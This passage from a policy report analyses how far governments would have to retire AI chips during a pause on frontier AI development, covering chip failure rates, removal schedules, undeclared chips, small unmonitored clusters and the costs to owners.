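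The stock of chips could shrink by a factor of 750 before a shortage made a run of this size impossible. Nobody could start 750 such runs tomorrow, because the chips are spread across many buildings, most are in use, and some lack the fast connections that training needs.

### Why a flat total does not limit the largest run

Suppose *g* is 3, production has stopped, and governments retire two thirds of the remaining chips every year. The stock falls from 24 million H100-equivalents to 8 million after one year, 2.7 million after two, and 33,000 after six. Even then, a developer that gathered all the remaining chips could do a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Six years of better algorithms would give that run 729 times the effective compute it would have had at the start.

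Governments would have held total effective compute constant throughout, but the share of the chip stock used for a run of this size would have risen from about 1/750 to nearly all of it. Retirement would limit such a run only after the surplus chips were gone.

If algorithms improved faster and governments retired chips at the matching rate, the surplus would run out sooner, but the effective compute of one run could rise by the same amount before then. If *g* were 6, for example, the surplus would last 3.7 years instead of six, and the rise could still be about 750-fold.

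No single owner has the whole stock, so each owner's surplus is smaller. The table below shows the surplus for four holders, assuming that *g* is 3 and that each retires the same share of its chips every year. Google's and China's holdings are their estimated shares of 24 million. The New Carlisle data centre, which Amazon built for Anthropic, has about 700,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI.

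| Holder | H100-equivalents | Runs of 10²⁶ FLOP at once | Years until only one run is possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 24 million | 750 | 6.0 |
| Google | 6 million | 190 | 4.8 |
| China | 2.4 million | 75 | 3.9 |
| New Carlisle | 700,000 | 22 | 2.8 |

A single site could therefore keep training models of this size for almost three years. At Grok 4's scale, the surplus would last about 16 months.

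Retirement would have some effect before then. A developer that kept its training run at full size while its chip stock shrank would have to give up experiments, customers or both. Many companies would refuse to lose that much revenue, and those that cut every use equally would train smaller models from the first year. But a government that valued one powerful model above everything else would accept these losses and keep its run at full size.

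Slow data movement also limits how many chips a single run can use efficiently. Epoch AI's limit of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP for an efficient three-month run corresponds to about 6.5 million H100s. Governments could therefore retire 73% of a stock of 24 million without lowering that limit. For *g* = 3, retiring that many would take more than a year.

### A target for the stock or for the largest cluster

Governments could instead cap the size of every cluster, meaning a group of chips connected well enough to train one model together. To hold the effective compute of a 90-day run at its starting level of 10²⁶ FLOP, they would set the cap at 32,000 H100-equivalents and then divide it by *g* each year. With *g* at 3, the cap would be about 10,700 after one year, 3,600 after two and 1,200 after three.

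The cap would affect the frontier at once, because New Carlisle would lose 95% of its chips before the first year began. It would also end growth at the largest data centres, which has outpaced growth in the whole stock. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year.

The two targets remove different chips first. Under a target for the whole stock, owners would choose which chips to give up, starting with old ones that use a lot of electricity for the work they do. The A100, Nvidia's leading chip before the H100, is an obvious candidate. Matching one 700-watt H100 takes about three A100s, which have a combined rated power of almost 1,300 watts.

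Retiring these old chips would meet the target only briefly. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia delivered about a million A100s and A800s (a version for the Chinese market) in 2022 and 2023. Together they equal only 320,000 H100-equivalents, or 1.3% of a stock of 24 million. The stock has grown so fast that chips more than a year old make up only about 38% of it. Even after retiring all of them, owners would have to retire 7 million H100-equivalents of newer chips to reach a two-thirds cut. They could still leave their best clusters untouched for much of the first year.

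A target for the size of the largest cluster would mean retiring the newest and most valuable chips first, at sites such as Colossus 2, New Carlisle, Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta and Meta's Prometheus. A university with a few hundred A100s could keep them all for several years. The owners of the large sites would resist harder, since they would lose hardware they had barely begun to pay off.

Owners would also look for ways to comply without destroying chips. An owner could divide a cluster of 700,000 H100-equivalents among 22 buildings so that each met the initial cap, then link the buildings with fast cables and train across them, unless the rules treated linked sites as one cluster. Even without such links, all the chips would still exist, and a government that abandoned the pause could bring them back together. A cluster cap can limit what developers train while the pause holds, but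 only permanently removing chips reduces the overhang if the pause breaks down.

Governments therefore need both targets, and the order of removal matters most when they can retire only a few chips. Retiring 10% of the stock would remove 2.4 million H100-equivalents. If owners retired their oldest chips, every leading cluster would remain intact. Taking the same number from the largest sites would be enough to empty three sites the size of New Carlisle.

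## How many chips wear out or are replaced each year

During a pause, the stock of chips would slowly shrink even if governments removed none, because some chips would break and owners would decide that others were no longer worth running. Each chip lost this way is one fewer that governments have to retire. The best records suggest that failures permanently remove about 1% to 4% of chips a year, far less than the two thirds needed if *g* is 3.

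Estimates of how long chips last vary widely, partly because "lifetime" can mean three things. A chip's physical life ends when it fails permanently. Its economic life ends when replacing it or switching it off would be more profitable for its owner than keeping it running. Its frontier life ends when developers stop using that type of chip to train leading models. Only physical failure reliably removes a chip from the installed base, because owners can sell a chip that is no longer profitable for them or move it from training to other work.

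### What the 9% failure rate measures

People often quote an annual failure rate of 9% for AI chips. It comes from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of how it trained its Llama 3 models. During 54 days of training on about 16,000 H100s, the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times. Meta attributed 148 of these interruptions to faulty GPUs (the type of AI chip that Nvidia makes) and 72 to the fast memory built into them. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, gives the exact number of chips as 16,384, so the annual rate is

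(148 + 72) / 16,384 × 365 / 54 ≈ 9%

Meta's table lists the 148 faulty GPUs as 30.1% of the 419 interruptions, but 148 is 35% of 419. If the percentage is right and the count is wrong, the annual rate is about 8%.

Zeoli mainly objects that Meta counted interruptions, not lost chips. All the chips in a training run like Meta's work in step, so one fault can stop thousands of them. The system then restarts from a saved copy of the model, and the faulty chip may need only a reset. Modern GPUs also have spare rows of memory and can switch to one when a row goes bad. According to Zeoli, this resolves most memory errors.

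One faulty machine can also interrupt a run repeatedly. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Meta run on about 32,000 GPUs in which corrupted calculations on seven servers caused 37 interruptions.

That later run was also more reliable, with 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day, compared with about 3.8 for Llama 3 (assuming eight GPUs per server). Faults in GPUs and their memory caused 30% of the interruptions, so the same calculation gives an annual rate of about 3% instead of 9%. Meta had fixed some common faults, but it had also become quicker to remove malfunctioning GPUs from the run, so the improvement doesn't prove that chips were lasting longer.

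### How many chips owners actually replace

Replacement records are a better guide to permanent losses. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) covers Delta, a computing cluster at the University of Illinois. Over 895 days, its operators replaced four of 448 A100s, or 0.36% a year. Those A100s had 14,821 critical errors, about 3,700 for every chip replaced. Over 146 days, the operators replaced two of 608 H100s, or 0.82% a year.

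Two replacements are too few for a precise estimate. Allowing for chance alone, the true H100 replacement rate could be anywhere from 0.1% to 3% a year. Delta's chips were also used fairly lightly, with average utilisation of 51% for the A100s and 41% for the H100s.

H100s may become less reliable as they age. Delta's H100s each have more than twice as much memory as its A100s, but they don't have more spare rows to replace bad ones. Attempts to replace a bad row failed eight times on the H100s in 146 days and never on the A100s in 895 days.

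An older generation of chips held up under heavier use. Oak Ridge National Laboratory ran 27,756 V100s, the generation before the A100, at over 80% utilisation for five and a half years. Zeoli reports that only 0.4% of them had a double-bit error, a memory fault that the chip can detect but not correct.

An earlier Oak Ridge machine, Titan, did worse. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues, 2020) covers more than 100,000 GPU-years of its operation. Titan had 18,688 GPUs at a time, and its operators had to repair them in three rounds, including one on the circuit boards. *SSH-Net* (2026), a later analysis of the Titan data, follows 19,319 GPUs until their first failure. It counts 3,093 that failed with a double-bit error and 1,127 that lost contact with the rest of the computer. Together these are 22% of the GPUs, or roughly 4% per year of operation. Permanent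 losses may have been lower, because some of these GPUs could return to service.

Heat explains some of the difference in lifespan between individual chips. Titan's operators pumped cold air in at the bottom of each cabinet, so the GPUs at the top ran hotter and failed sooner. Goedecke reports in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* that over 95% of GPUs in the coolest section survived three years. After six years, survival there ranged from a little over 60% in the worst positions to above 90% in the best.

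Titan is also the source of a much higher estimate. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, assumes that 30% of computing hardware is lost each year because Titan's GPUs lasted about 2.8 years on average before failing. At that rate, 100,000 GPU-years would have produced about 30,000 failures, but *SSH-Net* finds only 4,220 GPUs that had either of the two main types of failure. The 2.8-year average probably covers only the GPUs that failed.

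Other companies' failure rates are high, but they include repairable faults, so they don't give the share of chips lost for good. *ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that IBM had hardware failures of 2% to 5% a month in its AI clusters, many of which its suppliers had to repair. It also describes a Meta study of research clusters, which estimates the time between failures and recommends finding and repairing unreliable servers.

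A reasonable working estimate is that 1% of well-cooled modern chips wear out or are replaced each year. Titan's 4% is a cautious alternative, and Llama 3's 9% is best treated as an upper limit.

### The claim that chips last one to three years

Some commentators put the physical life of a busy AI chip at one to three years. Sayers (August 2026) repeated this estimate in *The Reason Why Data Center GPUs Have Such Short Lifespans* and blamed constant use, heat and a lack of maintenance.

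Goedecke traced the claim to a 2024 social media post by an anonymous investor. The post quoted an unnamed Google architect, who thought chips in constant heavy use would last "three years at most" but offered no failure data. Goedecke thinks the quotation came from a service that pays industry insiders for interviews, which would have rewarded the architect for sounding certain.

Statements from named executives suggest instead that chips last, although their companies benefit if investors believe this. Alphabet's head of infrastructure said in 2025 that seven- and eight-year-old TPUs were running at full utilisation, according to Zeoli. Fintool's *AWS CEO Matt Garman* (2026) reports that Garman told a conference in February 2026 that Amazon's cloud business had never retired an A100 server. Constellation Research's *AWS CEO Garman said space data centers likely to take longer* adds that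 this excludes servers that broke down or reached the end of their life. Garman's statement is therefore evidence that A100s are still profitable to run after almost six years, but not that few of them fail.

### When a chip stops paying

Investors are also arguing about depreciation, the practice of spreading a machine's cost over the years its owner expects to use it. According to *Hyperscaler depreciation* (Cooper, 2026), large cloud companies used to assume that servers would last three or four years and now assume five or six. The longer lifespan raises their reported profits, and the investor Michael Burry estimates that it will understate their costs by about $176 billion from 2026 to 2028.

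The companies disagree about how long their equipment will last. In early 2025, Amazon cut the assumed life of some equipment from six years to five because AI technology was changing so quickly. It also took charges of about $920 million, mostly for equipment it had decided to retire early. At about the same time, Meta extended the assumed life of most of its servers to five and a half years. Cooper thinks both could be reasonable, since an accounting life reflects one company's plans rather than a property of the hardware.

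The dispute matters less for a pause than the sums involved suggest, because Burry could be right about profits even if no chips leave the installed base. Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, argues that a working old chip doesn't prove that a company's accounts are right. A chip may also still work after its value in the accounts has fallen to zero.

A short economic life would matter more if it led owners to scrap chips. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* argued in December 2025 that owners would soon do so, because when a data centre has a limited power supply, every old chip uses electricity that a newer one could use to do more work. By that month, H100 rents had fallen from over $8 an hour to between $2 and $2.50, and the article judged that rents for both H100s and A100s were barely above their running costs.

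Later prices do not support that judgement. Zeoli estimates that an A100 costs about $0.40 an hour to run, while customers still pay $1.02 to $1.58 an hour six years after its launch. One-year contracts for H100s rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Cloud companies have kept earlier chips even longer. Google and Microsoft stopped offering the K80 about seven years after its launch, Microsoft dropped the V100 after eight years, and Google dropped the P100 after nine.

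Even then, many of the chips go to new owners. In *DumpsterCluster*, Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a working cluster from 128 second-hand V100s. A V100 cost about $10,000 at launch and sold for about $60 by March 2026. A company's retirement figures therefore overstate how much computing power the world has lost.

### Frontier life

The third lifetime, from a chip's release to the publication of the last leading model trained on it, is shorter. Epoch AI counted a model as leading if, at its release, it was among the ten models trained with the most compute. For five chip designs, starting with the V100, Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years and a range of 2.3 to 4.5 years. The median for all designs, including older ones, was 2.7 years.

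These figures apply to a type of chip, so an individual H100 bought two years after the H100's release has two fewer years of frontier use ahead of it. They also depend on new chips arriving, because developers move their largest runs to better hardware when they can get it. If production halted, the newest existing chips would stay at the frontier indefinitely. Governments should not count the end of a chip's frontier life as attrition.

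### Attrition compared with the required rate

The next table applies each estimate to a stock of chips, assuming no new production and a *g* of 3. The last column gives the highest *g* that each rate of loss could offset by itself. The results are calculations, not published findings.

| Source of the estimate | Chips lost each year | Growth in effective compute in a year | Highest *g* it could offset |
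|---|---|---|---|
| Delta's H100 replacements | 0.8% | 2.98-fold | 1.01 |
| First failures on Titan | 4% | 2.9-fold | 1.04 |
| Llama 3 interruptions | 9% | 2.7-fold | 1.1 |
| *GATE* | 30% | 2.1-fold | 1.4 |
| Three-year life, with equal numbers of chips of every age | 33% | 2-fold | 1.5 |
| Required rate | 67% | none | 3 |

Even at 9% a year, attrition would delay a tenfold rise in effective compute by only about ten weeks. Random failures alone would offset threefold annual algorithmic progress only if chips lasted 11 months on average, which is shorter than even the anonymous architect suggested.

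Attrition would matter more if algorithms improved slowly. If a strict research ban reduced *g* to 1.3, governments would need to remove 23% of chips a year, and *GATE*'s rate of loss would be more than enough. But *GATE*'s rate is hard to reconcile with Titan's records. At 4% a year, attrition would provide about a sixth of the required removals.

### Why the age of the stock matters

If chips last six years, less than a sixth of the stock wears out each year while most chips are new. The loss would be a sixth if the stock contained equal numbers of chips of every age, but the stock has been growing too fast for that.

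The stock's computing power grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. If it grew at that rate in earlier years too, and owners have scrapped few chips, about 15% of it comes from chips over two years old, 6% from chips over three and less than 1% from chips over five. (The share from chips more than *a* years old is 1/2.6ᵃ.) The stock grew faster still in 2023, so the oldest chips probably provide an even smaller share. In Zeoli's model of a fleet that grows 50% a year, 61% of chips are two years old or less. At 2.6-fold growth, chips of that age provide 85% of the computing power.

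Scrapping the oldest chips first would therefore remove little of the stock. If governments scrapped every chip over two years old and *g* were 3, effective compute would still grow about 2.6-fold in a year. To remove two thirds of the stock this way, they would have to scrap every chip more than five months old.

For the same reason, chips would wear out late in a pause. The table below assumes that production stops and that every chip lasts exactly three years or exactly six. It uses the same 2.6-fold past growth and a *g* of 3, and all its figures are calculated.

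| Years since production stopped | Stock left, three-year life | Stock left, six-year life | Effective compute, six-year life | Stock allowed if effective compute stays flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 99% | 3 times | 33% |
| 2 | 62% | 98% | 9 times | 11% |
| 3 | 0% | 94% | 25 times | 3.7% |
| 4 | 0% | 85% | 69 times | 1.2% |
| 5 | 0% | 62% | 150 times | 0.4% |
| 6 | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0.1% |

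If chips have a six-year life, 94% of the computing power remains after three years and 62% after five, and the remainder is lost within the following year. By then, developers could have trained models with about 150 times the effective compute available at the start.

Real chips would fail at different ages. If they failed at random and lasted six years on average, 61% would remain after three years and 43% after five. More would fail early than if every chip lasted exactly six years, but many would also last longer than that. Effective compute would still be about 106 times its starting level after five years.

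Even with a three-year life, 85% of the chips would remain after one year and 62% after two, so wear can't be relied on to limit capability at the start of a pause.

### How a pause would change attrition

Past retirement rates come from a market in which owners could buy better chips. In a pause without new production, an owner who scrapped an old chip would have no newer one to run on the same power, so Princeton CITP's argument about electricity would no longer apply. Rents would probably rise too, so even inefficient chips would be worth running. Retirement for economic reasons could fall almost to zero.

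Owners would also have more reason to repair and reuse what they had. Cao and colleagues ran their cluster for a year using only second-hand parts, including the motherboards and network cards. They stress-tested the chips before installing them and kept 10% extra as spares. If the owner of 100,000 chips ran 90,000 and stored 10,000, the spares could cover losses of 1% a year for about 11 years, or 4% a year for almost three. Owners could also take working parts from broken servers.

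Lighter use might make chips last longer. A ban on large training runs would end some of the most demanding work, but demand for existing AI services would continue, so owners might run their remaining chips harder. An owner who expected a long pause could instead run them more slowly and keep them cooler. Judging from Titan's records, better cooling would help.

Other effects of a pause would shorten chips' lives. Halting production of advanced memory would make some repairs impossible, and suppliers might close their repair services once they had no new chips to sell. Old hardware also loses software support. For example, Nvidia dropped the V100's generation from its main programming software in August 2025, although owners can keep using earlier versions.

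Governments could increase attrition by banning repairs and spare parts. If every failure in IBM's monthly rate of 2% to 5% became permanent, 22% to 46% of the affected hardware would be lost in a year. The top of that range is close to the 50% required when *g* is 2. The real effect would be smaller, because IBM's figure covers more than AI chips and owners could still move parts between machines.

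Without such a ban, most chips could outlast a long pause. A steady loss of 1% a year would leave 90% of them after ten years. A 4% loss would leave 66%, and a 9% loss would leave 39%. If *g* stayed at 3, holding effective compute flat over those ten years would require reducing the stock to 0.002% of its starting size.

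## A year-by-year removal schedule and what stops it

Wear removes perhaps 1% of chips a year, so governments would have to make nearly all the required removals themselves. The table below gives a schedule for a stock of 100 units, assuming that rate of wear and no new production. It uses two values of *g*, the working figure of 3 and a lower figure of 1.5, which is roughly what an enforced pause might average over several years once research has slowed. The figures were calculated for this report.

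| Year | Stock allowed at the end, *g* = 3 | Removed on purpose, *g* = 3 | Stock allowed at the end, *g* = 1.5 | Removed on purpose, *g* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 | 65.7 | 67 | 32.3 |
| 2 | 11 | 21.9 | 44 | 21.6 |
| 3 | 3.7 | 7.3 | 30 | 14.4 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 20 | 9.6 |

Over the four years, wear accounts for only 1.5 units of the removals when *g* is 3 and 2.4 units when *g* is 1.5. If chips failed at Titan's rate of 4%, wear would account for 6% of the first year's removals when *g* is 3 and about 12% when *g* is 1.5.

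To calculate how many chips to remove in the first year, governments need to know the size of the stock. The working figure is 24 million H100-equivalents in mid-2026. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* supports this figure, estimating that manufacturers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025 and that about 16 million of those were running, assuming that chips take three months to go into service. At 2.6-fold growth a year, the number running would have reached 26 million by mid-2026.

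With a stock of 24 million H100-equivalents, governments would have to remove 15.8 million in the first year if *g* is 3, and 7.8 million if it is 1.5. At the higher rate, the number removed each year then falls quickly, to about 580,000 in the fourth year, which is fewer than the New Carlisle data centre alone has.

Most of the removals therefore come when governments are least ready for them. If governments needed a year to prepare and *g* was 3, they would have to remove 89% of the stock in the following year to get back on schedule. *Article V Chip Consolidation*, a commentary on a draft treaty, published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a staged start in which countries declare and centralise data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents within 10 days, and those with more than 10,000 within another 30. Algorithms would improve by 13%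 in those 40 days, so even this short delay would put governments behind schedule by 11% of the stock.

### Every schedule ends at a floor

Some chips will stay in use whatever the schedule requires, either because people depend on them or because inspectors don't know about them. If these chips make up a share *f* of the original stock, governments can follow the schedule for

*t* = ln(1/*f*) / ln *g*

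years. If 20% of chips must stay to serve users, the schedule ends after 1.5 years at a *g* of 3 and after four years at 1.5. If users need none but 1.5% of chips are undeclared, it ends after 3.8 years or 10.4 years. From then on the stock is constant, and effective compute grows by a factor of *g* every year, as it would have done without any retirement.

The next table, which is also calculated, gives the end dates for several floors and the effective compute five years after the start, as a multiple of its original level.

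| Chips that stay | Schedule ends, *g* = 3 | Schedule ends, *g* = 1.5 | Effective compute after five years, *g* = 3 | Effective compute after five years, *g* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.2 years | 0.6 years | 194 times | 6 times |
| 20% | 1.5 years | 4.0 years | 49 times | 1.5 times |
| 5% | 2.7 years | 7.4 years | 12 times | unchanged |
| 1.5% | 3.8 years | 10.4 years | 3.6 times | unchanged |

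Halving the floor adds 7.6 months at a *g* of 3 and 1.7 years at a *g* of 1.5, however low the floor already is. Inspectors who improved from finding 98.5% of chips to finding 99.25% would halve the floor at great expense, and at a *g* of 3 the government would gain less than eight months. Slowing research would gain far more, because every end date is 2.7 times as far away at a *g* of 1.5 as at a *g* of 3.

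### Chips that serve users

A 20% floor would already be hard on customers, because there is little spare computing power. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, finds that chip production now limits how fast companies can add computing power, and that suppliers need years to expand manufacturing.

Governments might well protect a much larger share. In a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project suggests requiring AI companies to use 80% of their compute for serving customers and 20% for research. He proposes this as an early step in American regulation, not as part of a retirement plan. But if a pause protected 80% of all chips for customers, the schedule would end after 11 weeks at a *g* of 3, and after less than seven months at a *g*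 of 1.5.

Better algorithms would lower the floor, because fewer chips could serve the same customers. Once chip production has stopped, only software can keep providing such gains. Li's figures imply a 1.8-fold rise in agents per H100-equivalent, but that rise came largely from newer hardware, so it would not continue. Owners could still get some of it once by scrapping their oldest chips first.

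Software gains can be large. MIRI's catch-up example uses two Alibaba models. The older one, Qwen2.5-72B, uses all of its 72 billion parameters for each word it produces, while the newer Qwen3-30B-A3B uses about 3 billion, 24 times fewer. The newer model can lose much of that advantage if it reasons at length before answering.

The training estimates suggest a more cautious yearly rate. The compute needed to train a model is roughly proportional to its number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training text, while the compute needed to run it is roughly proportional to the number of parameters alone. If developers use a threefold gain in training efficiency to shrink the model and its training text equally, each shrinks by a factor of √3, or about 1.7. The number of chips needed to serve the same customers falls by the same factor.

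If this happened every year, the number of chips that users need would fall by a factor of √*g* a year, while the permitted stock fell by a factor of *g*. A schedule with a 20% floor would then last twice as long, 2.9 years at a *g* of 3 or 7.9 years at a *g* of 1.5. It would end with 4% of the chips left, all of them serving users.

Growing demand would undo this. CNAS expects demand for computing power to keep growing exponentially, and at a *g* of 3, growth of 1.7-fold a year would cancel the whole gain. To get the longer schedule, governments would have to ration AI services or let prices rise until demand stopped growing. A floor fixed at 20% is therefore a fair assumption if customers can keep buying more during the pause, but a pessimistic one if services are rationed.

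### Undeclared chips

The 1.5% figure comes from the team behind AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, reports in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the team estimates the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI sits in large data centres that countries could declare. The two numbers measure slightly different things and come from the same group, so they do not confirm each other.

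Estimates of chip smuggling provide a partial outside check on the undeclared share. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. That is 1.5% to 8% of the 20 million sold by then, with a median of 3.3%. If all of these chips stayed undeclared, the schedule would end after 2.3 to 3.8 years at a *g* of 3. Although the chips evaded American export controls, a Chinese government that joined a treaty could still declare them. The undeclared share could therefore be well below 3.3%, or above it if other countries have undeclared chips too.

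Even 1.5% of a stock of 24 million H100-equivalents is 360,000, enough for 11 training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP at once. Scher and colleagues argue that the risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. On that view, retirement does not reduce the risk from undeclared chips, and each year of growth before a pause increases that risk if the undeclared share stays the same.

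Retirement also makes the holders of undeclared chips relatively stronger. At a *g* of 3, the undeclared share of the remaining stock would rise from 1.5% to 41% after three years, and by the end of the schedule every remaining chip would belong to someone who had broken the rules.

This was the main objection when readers of the scenario proposed destroying a large part of the world's chips, along with the factories that make them. Someone replying from the AI Futures Project's side pointed out that a secret project with 100,000 chips would gain little strategic advantage in a world full of data centres, but might gain a great deal in a world that had given them up. The example was a project in 2040, after one or two orders of magnitude of algorithmic progress since 2030, that was a few years away from automating AI research.

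The reader who had made the proposal was less worried, thinking that the two powers would be too afraid of AI to try and that spies would have an over 70% chance of uncovering a secret project. The reader also expected most GPUs to break after about five years of use, which would hurt a project that couldn't buy replacements. The replacement records from Delta and the working V100s at Oak Ridge make the five-year estimate doubtful.

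The reply's guess that algorithms would improve by one or two orders of magnitude in ten years implies a *g* between 1.3 and 1.6. At those rates, a secret project with 1.5% of the chips would need 9 to 18 years to match the effective compute of the whole original stock, instead of 3.8 years. Astral Codex Ten similarly reports that the team expects a secret project with 1.5% of compute to need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion.

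The right date depends on where the project gets its algorithms. A project limited to its own experiments would progress slowly, because it would have few chips and few researchers. If legal research continued and the results leaked or were published, the project could use them without doing the research itself, and its *g* would be close to everyone else's. A pause that retires chips but leaves research open would therefore be the easiest kind to undermine with undeclared chips.

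### Small clusters outside monitoring

The draft treaty leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. These clusters matter because each one can train a model by itself, even though a thousand owners with 16 H100s each would have only 0.07% of the stock.

Sixteen H100s running for a year at 40% utilisation perform about 2 × 10²³ FLOP with 16-bit arithmetic. At 50% utilisation with 8-bit arithmetic, they perform about 5 × 10²³. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* rates an H100 at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second.

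The next table shows how long algorithms would have to improve before a one-year run on such a cluster could match a larger run that uses today's methods. The calculation assumes that small runs benefit from new algorithms as much as large ones do.

| Size of the run with today's methods | 16-bit, *g* = 3 | 8-bit, *g* = 3 | 16-bit, *g* = 1.5 | 8-bit, *g* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP, the treaty's ceiling | 1.5 years | 0.6 years | 4.0 years | 1.7 years |
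| 10²⁶ FLOP, the most that trained most Claude models of 2026 | 5.7 years | 4.8 years | 15 years | 13 years |

At a *g* of 3, an unmonitored cluster could therefore do the equivalent of a prohibited run with methods available 8 to 18 months into the pause. If the catch-up rate of 20-fold a year held, the time in the second row would shrink to about two years. Scale-dependent algorithms would lengthen all these times.

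Governments could respond by lowering the limit. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* suggests that the treaty's inspectors may need to reduce it to 8 H100-equivalents, which would offset 7.6 months of algorithmic progress at a *g* of 3. To keep pace with algorithms, governments would have to divide the limit by *g* every year. At a *g* of 3, it would fall from 16 H100-equivalents to 5 after one year and to 1 after two and a half years. If *g* were 1.5, it would take almost seven years to reach 1. According to the commentary, the limit was set at 16 partly because lower limits are harder to enforce and because very few individuals own that many chips.

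No plan to retire AI chips would cover ordinary computers, which fall below that limit. They are a distant concern for now. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* cites an estimate from the AI Futures Project's plan that training one frontier model would take 5% to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world, linked together. The largest successful decentralised run so far reached about 0.1% of frontier scale, and its participants used AI chips. But if algorithms improved threefold each year for three years, the same model would need only 0.2% to 0.4% of the world's phones and computers.

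### Whether governments could remove the chips in time

To remove 16 million H100-equivalents in a year, crews would have to take out almost 44,000 a day. That would be about 5,500 eight-chip servers a day if every chip were an H100, or about 2,400 if every chip were as fast as Google's TPUv7. At that rate, crews would empty a site the size of New Carlisle every 16 days.

The industry has recently installed chips on this scale. If the stock grew 2.6-fold in a year to reach 24 million H100-equivalents by mid-2026, owners installed about 15 million of them in those 12 months. Removing chips should be easier than installing them, since crews don't have to connect or test anything and could leave buildings, cooling and power lines in place. Destroying the chips and proving to a rival government that they are gone would add work, but that could continue after the chips had been disconnected and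 put under guard.

Governments would also have few owners to deal with at first. The five largest American owners hold 71% of the world's AI computing power, slightly more than the two thirds that governments would have to remove in the first year at a *g* of 3. In later years, the removals would have to reach smaller companies, universities and governments' own laboratories. Far fewer chips would remain by then, but each site would have fewer of them, so inspectors would have to visit more sites for the same reduction.

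Arms control offers no example of a large arsenal being cut at the full rate. In 1992 the United States cut its nuclear stockpile by about 28%, from roughly 19,000 warheads to 13,700. That is among the fastest yearly falls of any large arsenal, but removing chips at the same rate would offset a *g* of only 1.4.

Limits on labour and machinery are therefore unlikely to stop the first year's removals. A government that had decided to remove the chips could probably do so, but it is much less certain that any government would make that decision.

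### What owners and customers would lose

Governments would remove 16 million H100-equivalents in the first year, worth about $500 billion at the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100. That is more than four times Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the fiscal year to January 2025. The $500 billion figure is an upper estimate, because newer chips cost less for the same computing power.

Owners would have written off little of the chips' purchase price. If the stock has grown 2.6-fold a year, the average chip is about a year old. A company that spreads the cost over six years would still have more than four fifths of it on its books.

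Removing chips early is expensive because their owner has to recover the same outlay in less time. Epoch AI estimates that a typical American AI data centre with one gigawatt of computing equipment costs about $8.5 billion a year, including the yearly share of what its owner paid for the servers and the building. The figure is $7 billion if the computing equipment lasts seven years and about $13 billion if it lasts three. Under a continuous schedule at a *g* of 3, the average chip would have 11 months left.

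Customers would lose the work the chips do. At the March 2026 contract price of $2.35 an hour, renting 16 million H100-equivalents for a year would cost about $330 billion, again an upper estimate for newer chips. The real loss to customers is hard to judge. Owners would switch off the least valuable work first, so removing the first million chips would do less harm than removing the last million. But demand already exceeds supply, so prices would rise sharply for anyone who still needed computing power. CNAS warns that rising chip costs could price out researchers and scientists even without a pause.

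Governments could pay compensation. The reader who proposed destroying the factories as well conceded that this would be expensive and that the stock market would crash, but argued that any serious pause would cause much of the crash anyway, because share prices already reflect expectations of rapid growth. That reader guessed that announcing a pause alone would cause a crash 30% to 50% as large as announcing the destruction of chips and factories. Another participant thought even 30% might be too high, since investors could hope that a pause would end soon, but destroyed equipment would not come back.

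### Owners' resistance

Companies would resist such losses, and they have succeeded when less was at stake. Forethought notes that Nvidia successfully lobbied the American government to remove export controls on its chips. Under the AI Futures Project's plan, a country that broke the deal would lose its data centres, chip factories and robots, and Forethought expects the pressure against carrying out that threat to be orders of magnitude greater than in Nvidia's case. Retiring chips would threaten a smaller part of the economy than that penalty would, so the resistance should fall somewhere between the two cases.

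Opponents would have an advantage because citizens and companies would feel the losses at once, while the benefit would be harm that did not happen. Forethought adds that presidents change and that public support for a pause may fade. These problems matter more for retirement than for a single act of destruction, because governments would have to order new removals every year. At a *g* of 3, a government that stopped after two years would have removed 89% of the chips, yet effective compute would reach nine times its original level two years later.

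The remaining owners would also have more to lose each year. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, then after three years one chip can do the work that took 27 at the start, and the shortage of chips would raise its rental price. An owner who gave up old chips without much protest in the first year might go to court to keep the same number in the third.

The reader who proposed destruction, however, trusts governments far more to control physical objects, such as chips, factories and lithography machines, than to control algorithms. The reader expected regulators to spend months deciding whether a new method was dangerous while companies in several countries copied it, and doubted that regulation could slow algorithmic progress more than twofold. The AI Futures Project replied that a world with enough political will for the Project's plan might well have enough to dismantle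 the chip supply chain, and that doing so could be as good as the plan or better.

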